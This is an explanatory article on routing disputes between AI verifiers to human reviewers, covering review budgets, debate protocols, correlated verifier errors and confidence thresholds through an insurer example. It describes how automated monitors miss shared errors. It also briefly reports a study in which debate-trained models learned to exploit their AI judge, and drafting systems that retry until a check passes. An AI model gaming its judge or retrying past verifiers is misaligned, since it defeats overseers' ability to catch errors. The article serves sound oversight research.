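# Escalating disputes between AI verifiers to human reviewers: debate, tiebreaks and the human review budget

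## What a human tiebreak is and why review time is scarce

Organisations that run AI systems at scale now use other AI systems to check much of what those systems produce. An oversight pipeline is the sequence of automated and human checks that an output or action goes through before the organisation accepts it, rejects it or uses it for training. Human reviewers usually come near the end and see a small part of what enters the pipeline, so how well it works depends on which cases reach them and how much work each case takes.

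Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft replies to policyholders. A customer asks whether her policy covers damage from a burst pipe, and the model drafts a reply saying that it does. Two verifiers, which are automated checkers that give verdicts on outputs and are usually language models themselves, check the draft. One accepts it, and the other rejects it because the policy excludes homes left empty for more than thirty days. The pipeline has no rule for choosing between them, so it sends the case to a person. Sending a case from an automated check to a stronger check or to a person is called escalation. The reviewer finds the exclusion, sees that the customer had been away for two weeks, and approves the reply. Her verdict is a human tiebreak, a person's decision that settles a case on which automated verifiers disagree.

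The reviewer spent six minutes on this case. That time comes out of the review budget, which is the human review time available in a period, measured in minutes or cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the pipeline decides without a person.

### Why the budget runs short

Some of the clearest measurements of the shortage come from software companies, which record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged.) The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so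 the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment also fell, from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Those silent approvals may partly reflect approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate, but the data are not enough to tell. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure is coarse because it misses defects that nobody has found. The company also adopted AI tools enthusiastically and did not cap its spending on them, so its reviewers were probably under more pressure than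 those at most firms.

A second dataset supports the same conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as they did in early 2024. AI review does not clearly save people time either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the claim that using AI for review removes the difficulty with volume. Its interviews suggest that a heavy load may lead people to adopt AI review.

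### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The idea that a machine should hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong is almost seventy years old. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read printed characters, treated recognition as a decision under risk and gave separate weights to a wrong reading, a refusal to read and a correct reading. Under these weights, the machine should refuse whenever guessing would carry a higher average penalty than refusing. Researchers call this the reject option. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rule for refusing and how the error rate depends on the refusal rate. A machine that follows the rule can make fewer errors only by leaving more characters for someone else to read.

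Chow's approach requires a number for how bad a refusal is, and few organisations can give one. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts that El-Yaniv and Wiener set such numbers aside for this reason and studied the trade-off between coverage and risk, where risk in the simplest case is the error rate on the cases the classifier decides. This version is called selective classification or selective prediction. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pose the problem. One can either set a maximum risk and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise risk.

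Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the error rate and let it determine the coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier decides. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their method could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses. At that error rate, the classifier decided almost 60% of the test images, and the rest still needed an answer from another source. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers has to set the coverage first, because its staff can only take so many cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network for this situation, in which the user specifies the coverage.

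Selective prediction lets a model refuse to decide a case, but does not account for what happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that in practice a person then has to decide, and may do worse than the model. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but performs badly on tumours without pigment. If a doctor is even less accurate on those tumours, the model should decide despite its uncertainty instead of passing them on. They called their approach learning to defer, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) adds a review budget, which can cap the share of cases the model defers because the human's time is limited.

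*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes methods going back to the early 1990s that use disagreement between models as a sign of doubt. These methods run several models on the same input and reject it when the models strongly disagree. The insurer's pair of verifiers is the smallest possible version of this setup.

### A person who judges arguments

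All of this work concerns who should decide a case. It does little to make the case easier for the reviewer, and some cases may be too hard for any reviewer in the time available. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, took up that problem in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a model, and is weaker than the two systems or has less information. In the 2018 version, both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

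In their example, a person asks two debaters where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. She leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She follows a single line of objection and reply until it reaches something she can judge, without surveying the world's destinations or listing everything that bears on these two. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good can still count the score once two champions have played the game out.

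The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question and supported the claim with an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

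To test whether debate helps, experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. In the experiments described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant was equally likely to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. Consultancy resembles the ordinary position of a reviewer who reads one confident answer with nobody to contradict it.

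In a debate, one system would quote the exclusion for empty homes and the other would quote the dates on which the customer was away. The insurer's reviewer would then check two passages instead of a whole policy. Whether this saves her time is a separate question from whether it makes her more accurate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), previous work had not analysed how much human oversight debate requires.

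### Verdicts that train and verdicts that decide

Irving and colleagues recognized that human time is scarce, but they were considering training, where people need to judge only some of the debates. A model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the rest. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The human verdicts are used as labels, and through the predictor they shape many outputs that no person reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also concerns training, and examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for rewarding a stronger model.

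In deployment, a verdict settles one action, such as whether the insurer sends the letter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a simple version of this decision, in which a person with a limited budget must decide whether to accept one claim from a language model even though she cannot reproduce the argument behind it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses people only during training. Its motivating case is a long legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions, but having an expert read the whole document carefully to produce one training label would be prohibitively expensive. Human raters instead answer a small number of questions about parts of the work. Once the model is in use, the debate still runs but without people, and the system accepts the first model's output as long as the second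 model points out no flaw. A pipeline with human tiebreaks differs only in that, when the second model objects, a person decides whether the objection holds.

Mistakes have different consequences in training and deployment. A wrong training label harms nobody directly, and if reviewers' errors are scattered, the correct labels can outweigh it. A mistake that reviewers make consistently is far worse, because training then rewards the model for repeating it. There is reason to expect models to find such weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models against an AI judge, concludes that with current methods, debate training by default produces a model that exploits the judge, unless the designers restrict the players. A wrong verdict in deployment affects only one customer, but it may be impossible to reverse once the insurer has paid the claim. Deployment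 also allows less time for review, because the customer with the burst pipe is waiting for a reply, whereas a team that needs labels can choose which cases to label and finish next week.

One verdict can do both jobs, because the reviewer's decision settles the dispute over the letter today and may enter the training data next month. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, aims to combine human and AI ratings into a signal good enough for training, evaluation and monitoring.

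### An example with 10,000 outputs a day

This example uses invented round numbers to show the shortage. The insurer's model writes 10,000 outputs a day, and two verifiers each accept or reject every one. Each verifier is wrong on 5% of outputs. Five reviewers each work six productive hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. At six minutes a case, the daily review budget is 300 ordinary reviews. The reviewers are right on 90% of disputed cases.

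The number of disputes depends on whether the verifiers err on the same outputs. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of outputs, or 950 a day. Both are wrong on another 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 25 a day, but they agree on those, so no dispute reveals the error. Reviewing all 950 disputes would take 5,700 minutes, the daily work of nearly sixteen people. The five reviewers on staff can settle 300. Staffing therefore sets coverage at 97%, and 650 disputes a day end without a human tiebreak.

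When two equally accurate verifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half of the time, so following either one is no better than tossing a coin. A human tiebreak is worth having in these cases because the reviewers decide 270 of 300 disputes correctly, compared with 150 for a coin toss.

The 90% may well be too high. Jain and colleagues had people check 280 AI-written sentences on which an automated fact-checker had low confidence. The people were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. At 71.3%, the insurer's 300 tiebreaks would produce about 214 correct decisions. The raters were online recruits not selected for skill at checking facts, so specialists might do better, but the 71.3% comes from majority votes, and a single rater might do worse. Each rater checked about 25 sentences an hour, but sentences across the whole study received an average of 5.5 ratings, so settling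 one case took roughly thirteen minutes of human time.

The builder of this pipeline has three decisions to make. The first is which 300 of the 950 disputes to escalate, and whether to use any of those 300 reviews on the 9,050 outputs where the verifiers agree. The second is what to show the reviewer. She might get only the draft and the policy, the two verdicts with their reasons, or a debate that has narrowed the dispute to one clause. This choice affects both the six minutes and the 90%.

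No one has time to review the remaining replies. The insurer can send them, withhold them, or keep them until tomorrow, when another 650 will join the queue. The right default depends on which error does more harm. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) deals with scientific problems where valid solutions are rare, so it requires the verifier to pass nearly all valid solutions to the experts and, within that limit, to filter out as many invalid ones as possible. An insurer that fears a false promise of cover more than a slow reply would instead hold back some correct replies in order to stop more wrong ones. For code, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

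## Choosing the signals that send a case to a person

So far the insurer's pipeline calls a reviewer only when its two verifiers disagree, so nobody reads the other 9,050 outputs, even when the payment is large or the policy is unusual. Four other signals could send some of them to a person: a verifier's low confidence, high stakes, an unfamiliar input, and repeated automated rejections of the same piece of work.

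### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between verifiers | Errors that only one verifier makes | Errors that all verifiers make |
| Low confidence | Hard cases, including some on which the verifiers agree | Confident errors |
| High stakes or irreversibility | Costly errors, whatever their cause | Frequent small errors, and cases whose stakes the pipeline misjudges |
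| Unfamiliar input | Cases unlike those on which anyone has tested the verifiers | Errors on inputs that look routine |
| Repeated blocks | Faulty rules, and systems that retry until something passes | Bad outputs that pass the first time |

A stakes rule escalates cases in which an error would be serious, whether or not there is any sign of one. Under such a rule, a letter that promises to rebuild a house goes to a reviewer even if both verifiers accept it with full confidence. Most of the letters escalated this way will be correct, so the insurer has to keep the category narrow. Irreversibility needs a separate test, because the insurer may never recover a wrong payment, whereas it can soon correct a wrong refusal. A rule for unfamiliar inputs escalates cases unlike those on which the insurer has measured its verifiers. If the 5% error rate comes from ordinary household policies, it is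 weak evidence of how often the verifiers will be wrong about a houseboat.

Low confidence is a useful signal if a verifier's confidence tracks its accuracy, but models can be confident in the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice the rate expected by chance. On wrong answers shared by GPT-4.1 and the Claude models, confidence averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is small, but it shows that a confidence rule can miss the same errors as a disagreement rule.

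Repeated rejections are a useful signal when the drafting model can try again after each one. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad draft gets through is 14% after three drafts and 40% after ten. Calling a person after the third rejection limits the model to three tries. It also lets the person catch a rule that keeps rejecting a correct letter.

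### How correlated errors shorten the queue

Disagreement between verifiers is an easy signal to use because the pipeline already has their verdicts. It misses shared errors, where all the verifiers agree but are wrong. These errors are more common when the verifiers tend to fail on the same outputs.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that each verifier gets wrong, and let *c* be the correlation between their errors. If *c* is 0, the errors are independent, and if *c* is 1, the verifiers fail on exactly the same outputs. With independent errors, both would be wrong on a share *e*² of outputs. Correlation adds *c* times the variance of a single verifier's errors, which is *e*(1 − *e*). The probability of a shared error on a yes-or-no verdict is therefore:

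*e*² + *c* · *e*(1 − *e*)

Subtracting this from *e* gives the probability that one particular verifier is wrong alone, which is *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *c*). Either verifier can be the one that is wrong, so they disagree with probability:

2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)

With *e* = 0.05, raising *c* from 0 to 0.4 reduces disputes over the insurer's 10,000 outputs from 950 to 570 and increases shared errors from 25 to 215. Each verifier still makes 500 errors a day.

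When *c* rises from 0 to 0.4, more wrong decisions take effect, but a manager who watches only the queue would see an improvement. Disputes fall by 40%, so the 300 daily reviews cover more than half of them instead of less than a third. If the insurer holds every unreviewed dispute until someone can read it, the wrong decisions that take effect are the reviewers' own 30 mistakes plus the shared errors. The total is 55 a day at *c* = 0 and 245 at *c* = 0.4. Extra staff would also help less at *c* = 0.4. Even with enough reviewers to settle every dispute, the insurer would make 272 wrong decisions a day, compared with 120 at *c* = 0.

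A reviewer who reads agreed outputs at random finds shared errors slowly, at a rate of about one in every 44 outputs when *c* = 0.4. She can use stakes and unfamiliarity to choose the agreed outputs most worth reading, but the insurer can only estimate how many shared errors there are from a random audit.

### Measured correlation between models

The 0.4 in the example is close to what researchers have found, and it may be optimistic for the strongest models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) analyzed 130 models' answers to two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models.

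Their measure builds on error consistency, an older measure that takes how often two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate expected from their accuracies alone, and divides by the largest excess possible. For two verifiers with equal error rates, error consistency equals *c*. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

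The same study also found that models gave higher marks to other models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the relation held after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. An insurer should therefore compare its verifiers' mistakes with those of the model that drafts the letters, as well as with each other's.

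*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. The results show that models often make the same particular mistake, but the percentages are not values of *c*, because two verifiers that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

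Two studies from 2026 directly measure the correlation between models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When all nine models agreed, they were right on 90.9% of items, and when any of them disagreed, the majority was right on 63.1%. By these figures, flagging every disagreement would have flagged about nine in ten of the panel's wrong answers. It would also have flagged 68% of all items, which is more than most review budgets allow. Kohli chose a third of the items because people disagreed about them, so ordinary work should produce fewer disputes.

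*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. They were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error at 7.7 times the rate expected from independent models. At that correlation, the insurer would see only 418 disputes a day, and another 291 cases would raise no dispute because the verifiers made the same error.

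Part of the 0.56 may come from faulty answer keys, because when a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to fail. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels for a weaker set of models, the correlation hardly changed. The strongest models are more exposed to this problem, since a few bad labels make up a larger share of their 8% error rate. The insurer's verifiers do a different task with a lower error rate, so the insurer needs to measure its own *c*. Kohli's estimates settled at about 200 items, but those models were wrong on around a third of them. At a 5% error rate, each verifier would make about ten errors on 200 items, too few for a useful estimate.

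### What makes verifiers more independent

Buying the second verifier from another company may not make its errors much less correlated with the first's. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different providers were about as correlated as three versions of Google's Gemini. A different family is worth trying, but the insurer has to check whether it reduces the correlation.

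Changing the instructions had even less effect. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the randomness of the models' output, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, it rose to 0.46.

Error correlation dropped most when strong models were combined with weak ones. In Hossain and colleagues' data, a leading commercial model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) had an average error correlation of 0.07. However, the weak models were right on only 66% of pairs. Applied to 10,000 cases, the study's averages imply that two strong verifiers would disagree on about 650 and share about 480 errors. Replacing one of them with a weak verifier would cut the shared errors to about 360 but raise the disputes to about 3,500, or roughly 25 extra disputes for each shared error removed. A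 weak verifier is better used to rank the agreed outputs for occasional checks than to send a case to a person every time it disagrees.

Giving the models separate evidence may do more. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether 800 claims made by reviewers of scientific papers were correct, once from the authors' discussion with the reviewers and once from the paper itself. A person settled the disputes in each version, and the two resulting sets of labels matched on only 175 claims. Both versions used the same models, so the evidence accounted for much of the difference. This does not prove that separate evidence makes errors more independent, because a paper and its authors' replies can support different conclusions about a claim. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues gave all their models the same material, so their studies don't test this either.

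Tools are promising for a similar reason, since an ordinary program and a language model are unlikely to make the same mistake. The insurer could have one verifier read the policy while the other looks up the customer's travel dates and counts the days with a program.

### Why verifiers disagree

A dispute over the burst pipe can have at least five causes, and only some of them need a reviewer's verdict.

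**One verifier may have made a mistake**, such as overlooking the exclusion for empty homes. A stronger check or a human tiebreak settles the case, and the insurer should record which verifier was wrong so that it can correct repeated errors. The reviewer must also be able to reject both verifiers' answers. In *Peerify*, the person who broke ties found neither model's label correct in 8% of disputes when the models had read the discussion and 10% when they had read the paper.

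A verifier's decisions can vary randomly, so it may accept a letter on one run and reject it on the next. Running it several more times reveals this variation, which takes little compute and doesn't require a person.

Verifiers may disagree because of **missing information**. For example, one may have seen the customer's travel dates while the other saw only the policy. The system should then fetch what is missing and run both again, since a human reviewer without the dates couldn't decide either. This cause is common even in factual matters. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found that models disagreed on 41.4% of objective claims and 38.2% of subjective ones, though they had expected more disputes over opinions than facts. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding one fact in a long paper, where two models that retrieve different passages reach different conclusions.

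**An ambiguous rule.** Suppose a neighbour slept in the house twice while the customer was away for six weeks. The policy does not define "empty", so both verifiers' readings are defensible. A tiebreak settles this letter, but the same question will come up again, and another reviewer may answer it differently. If this clause caused 40 disputes a day, they would take 240 minutes, or 13% of the review budget. The person who wrote the rule should amend it so the verifiers can apply the new wording. *Peerify* shows how errors can cluster around a vague boundary. Of the 29 claims on which its automated labels differed from those of human annotators, 20 involved the category "partially supported".

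Some disputes come from a real difference of values. Two verifiers can agree on the facts and the wording but disagree on whether an anxious customer should get a quick answer or a cautious one. More evidence will not settle this, and clearer language will not help until someone decides which aim comes first. A person with authority over the policy should make that decision and write it down, because a reviewer who settles such cases one at a time is making company policy without having been asked to.

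The pipeline can separate most of these causes automatically. If a verdict changes when the verifier runs again, the cause is random variation. If the verifiers cite different documents, one of them probably lacks information. If they quote the same clause but interpret it differently, the rule may be ambiguous, or one of them may have misread it. These labels are guesses, but they let the insurer send a group of similar disputes to the rule's author instead of sending each one to a reviewer.

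### Automated steps before a person

The cheapest response to a dispute is to resample, or run the same verifiers again. The insurer should fix the number of runs in advance and take each verifier's majority verdict, because rerunning the verifiers until they happen to match would turn real disputes into false agreement. If the dispute remains, a third verifier can look at it, preferably one with different evidence or tools. The next step is an automated debate, which is more expensive.

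Such a debate needs a rule for when to stop. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes one for debates that compare two answers to the same question. In the multi-round version, each answer has one model arguing for it. A judge model scores both arguments and gives feedback, and the debaters revise their arguments in the next round. The debate ends when the gap between the scores stops changing, or when it reaches a limit on rounds or text. A panel of model jurors then reads the transcript and votes, and the judge's total score breaks any tie.

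Of 1,200 debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and the average debate ran for 2.71 of a possible five rounds. The stopping rule used 40% less text than five fixed rounds would have, and forcing debates to continue past the stopping point changed only 6% of verdicts. On a set of conversational questions, D3 matched human preferences 86.3% of the time, against 72.5% for a single model, but it cost $0.47 per comparison, against $0.09 for the single model. Debating all 950 of the insurer's daily disputes would cost about $450, whereas human review would take 95 hours.

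These accuracy figures cover all comparisons, including easy ones, so D3 would probably do worse on disputes alone. Every role in the main experiments used the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with jurors playing characters such as a retired ethics professor. Harrasse and colleagues found that using five jurors instead of one raised accuracy by 8.8 points even without the characters. Since the five were copies of one model, the gain probably came from averaging out random variation, and errors the model makes consistently would remain. Scores can also be stable when the answer is wrong, because debaters that share a misreading won't challenge it.

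D3 always ends with an automated verdict. To use it before a human tiebreak, the insurer would instead send a case to a reviewer when the jury is closely split or the debate reaches its limit before the scores settle. High-stakes cases should go directly to a person.

### Whether a third model could always break the tie

If the verifiers' errors are independent, there is a strong case for settling disputes with a third model instead of people. A third verifier with a 5% error rate would be right on 95% of the 950 disputes, compared with 90% for the human reviewers, and it could settle all of them. Including the 25 shared errors, the insurer would make about 73 wrong decisions a day, fewer than if human reviewers settled every dispute.

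The result changes when some outputs are hard for every model. Suppose each output has its own difficulty, which sets the chance that any verifier gets it wrong, and the verifiers otherwise err independently. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice, with an average error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the third verifier is right on only 69% of disputes. Disputed outputs are harder than average, so a model's overall accuracy overstates how well it breaks ties. The third verifier would still beat a coin toss, so it is useful for disputes that no reviewer has time to read. It would settle about 175 of the 570 disputes wrongly, and the 215 shared errors would never reach it.

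Experiments with larger panels gave similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. In Kohli's study, established methods for more sophisticated voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors. There are exceptions, such as the panel in *SynthAVE*, which outperformed each of its members.

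The insurer can test a candidate third model on the 300 disputes its reviewers settle each day, without showing the model their verdicts. One day of cases is enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points. Because the reviewers are wrong on 10% of disputes, even a perfect model would agree with them only 90% of the time, so a second reviewer should examine a sample of the cases where the model and the reviewers disagree before the insurer rejects the model.

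No such test covers cases where the first two verifiers agree and are wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found four genuine examples among 198 science problems, where all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer. In one, every model gave a reaction's energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A fifth model trained on similar textbooks might well follow the same convention.

A third model can't settle disputes over values, for a different reason. Its vote on whether a worried customer needs speed or caution would reflect how its developer trained it, and the insurer would still have to decide what it wants its letters to do.

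## Setting the threshold for accepting an automated verdict

If the insurer wants to use confidence as a signal, it has to set a confidence threshold, the level above which the pipeline accepts an automated verdict without human review. The right threshold depends on how often the accepted verdicts are wrong and on whether reviewers would do better than the verifier on the remaining cases.

### Calibration and ranking

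A verifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Language models often do badly on this measure when they judge other models' work. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It was right 72% of the time, but its expected calibration error was about 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. The error was nearly the same whether they used the probability the model gave to its answer or asked it to state its confidence. An insurer that set its threshold at 90% and expected 10% of the accepted verdicts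 to be wrong could find that far more than 10% were wrong.

Misleading confidence scores are fairly easy to correct with labelled cases. If the verifier is right on only 70% of the letters it scores at 90% confidence, the insurer can treat a score of 90% as 70%. Standard corrections never reverse the order of two cases, though, so they don't help when the verifier is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

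A different measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For GPT-4-turbo, Jung and colleagues measured 64% using the model's probabilities and 55% using its stated confidence. A threshold's usefulness depends mainly on how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, because the insurer can measure the error rate above any threshold but cannot find a useful one if the ranking is poor.

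### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues designed selective evaluation, which applies selective classification to models acting as judges. The user sets a maximum rate of disagreement with people among accepted cases, such as 10%, and how confident they want to be, such as 90%, that the chosen threshold will keep disagreement within that limit.

The procedure works with any confidence score, but a better score allows more coverage. Jung and colleagues built theirs by running the judge model up to five times on each case. In each run, the model sees a few of one human annotator's past choices and estimates what that annotator would choose. The score is the average probability of the most likely answer, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on the chatbot answers, this score cut the calibration error from about 22 points to under 10 and raised the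 AUROC from 64% to 72%. Imitating real people accounts for only a small part of the improvement in calibration, since examples with random labels cut the error to about 11 points. An insurer with no record of its reviewers' individual habits could therefore get most of the benefit by varying the prompt.

People then label a random sample of cases, called the calibration set, which numbered 500 in most of the experiments. They label cases with confident automated verdicts as well as doubtful ones, so they can find verdicts that are confident but wrong.

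For each candidate threshold, the user counts the labelled cases that score at or above it and the disagreements among them. A low count may be luck, so the test uses an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. Suppose 200 of the insurer's labelled letters score above a threshold and the verifier disagrees with the reviewers on 12 of them. The upper bound is the rate *R* at which a count of 12 or fewer would still have a 10% chance:

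P(Binomial(200, *R*) ≤ 12) = 0.10

The solution is *R* = 8.76%, which is below the 10% tolerance, so the threshold passes. Three more disagreements would make it fail:

| Disagreements in 200 | Observed rate | Chance of so few if the true rate is 10% | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0% | 3.2% | 8.8% | Passes |
| 14 | 7.0% | 9.3% | 9.9% | Passes |
| 15 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 10.5% | Fails |

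Jung and colleagues run this test on the strictest threshold first, move down in a fixed order, and stop at the first failure. The chance of ending with an unsafe threshold is at most 10%, because that can happen only if the first unsafe threshold tested passes. It would not be safe for the insurer to test fifty thresholds and keep the lowest one that passed, because a bad threshold might pass by luck. The starting threshold can't be so strict that fewer than 22 labelled cases fall above it, because with a 10% tolerance it would then fail even if the verifier and the reviewers agreed on all of them.

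The last part of the procedure is a cascade of judges. A cheap model reviews every case and decides those where its confidence meets a threshold. The rest go to a stronger model with its own threshold, then to a stronger one still, and any that remain go to a person. Each model is calibrated only on the labelled cases that the earlier models passed on. The permitted 10% chance of failure is divided among the models, so with three models each test needs about 97% confidence. At that level, a threshold passes with at most 12 disagreements in 200.

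### Results with older models

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages matter less than the comparison between methods. In one test, the models chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, with a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target 90.8% of the time, close to the promised 90%, and decided 55.7% of cases on average.

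Two simpler methods met the target much less often. One accepted GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90%. It decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs. The other chose the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was under 10%, without allowing for chance. With GPT-4-turbo, it decided 57.7% of cases and met the target in 47.5% of runs. The full procedure's coverage was two percentage points lower than this second method's, but it met the target almost twice as often.

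On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade decided 77.6% of cases at about a fifth of the cost. The saving depends on running each model only once per case. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo verdict on each case, and it decided only about two percentage points more of the cases than with one simulated annotator.

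The cases that the cascade declined were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements for each case in a sample from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of the annotators chose the majority answer when the cascade had decided the case, but 82% did when it had declined. The insurer should therefore expect its reviewers to be less accurate on low-confidence letters than on ordinary ones.

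### Learning a better ranking

The procedure works best if disagreement with people falls steadily as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this does not always happen, even with simulated annotators. They instead trained a small neural network to produce the confidence score from the probabilities the judge gives when shown different sets of annotators' examples. Training uses pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it disagreed, and penalizes the network unless it scores the first higher by some margin. A wide margin makes the ranking more likely to hold on new cases but is harder to achieve, so training also adjusts the margin.

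Jin and colleagues compared the learned score with the older one, simulated annotators, on four datasets, using two cascades of three open-weight models and a target of 85% agreement. The learned score met the target more often in all eight comparisons, usually by three to nine percentage points, with the same or higher coverage. But it met the target in the promised 90% of runs in only two of the eight comparisons, and the older score also did so in two. The worst results were on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. On that dataset, the older score met the target in 37% and 47% of runs with the two cascades, and the learned score in 43% and 52%. When the models' own probabilities were used as the confidence score, none of the 1,000 runs met the target with either cascade.

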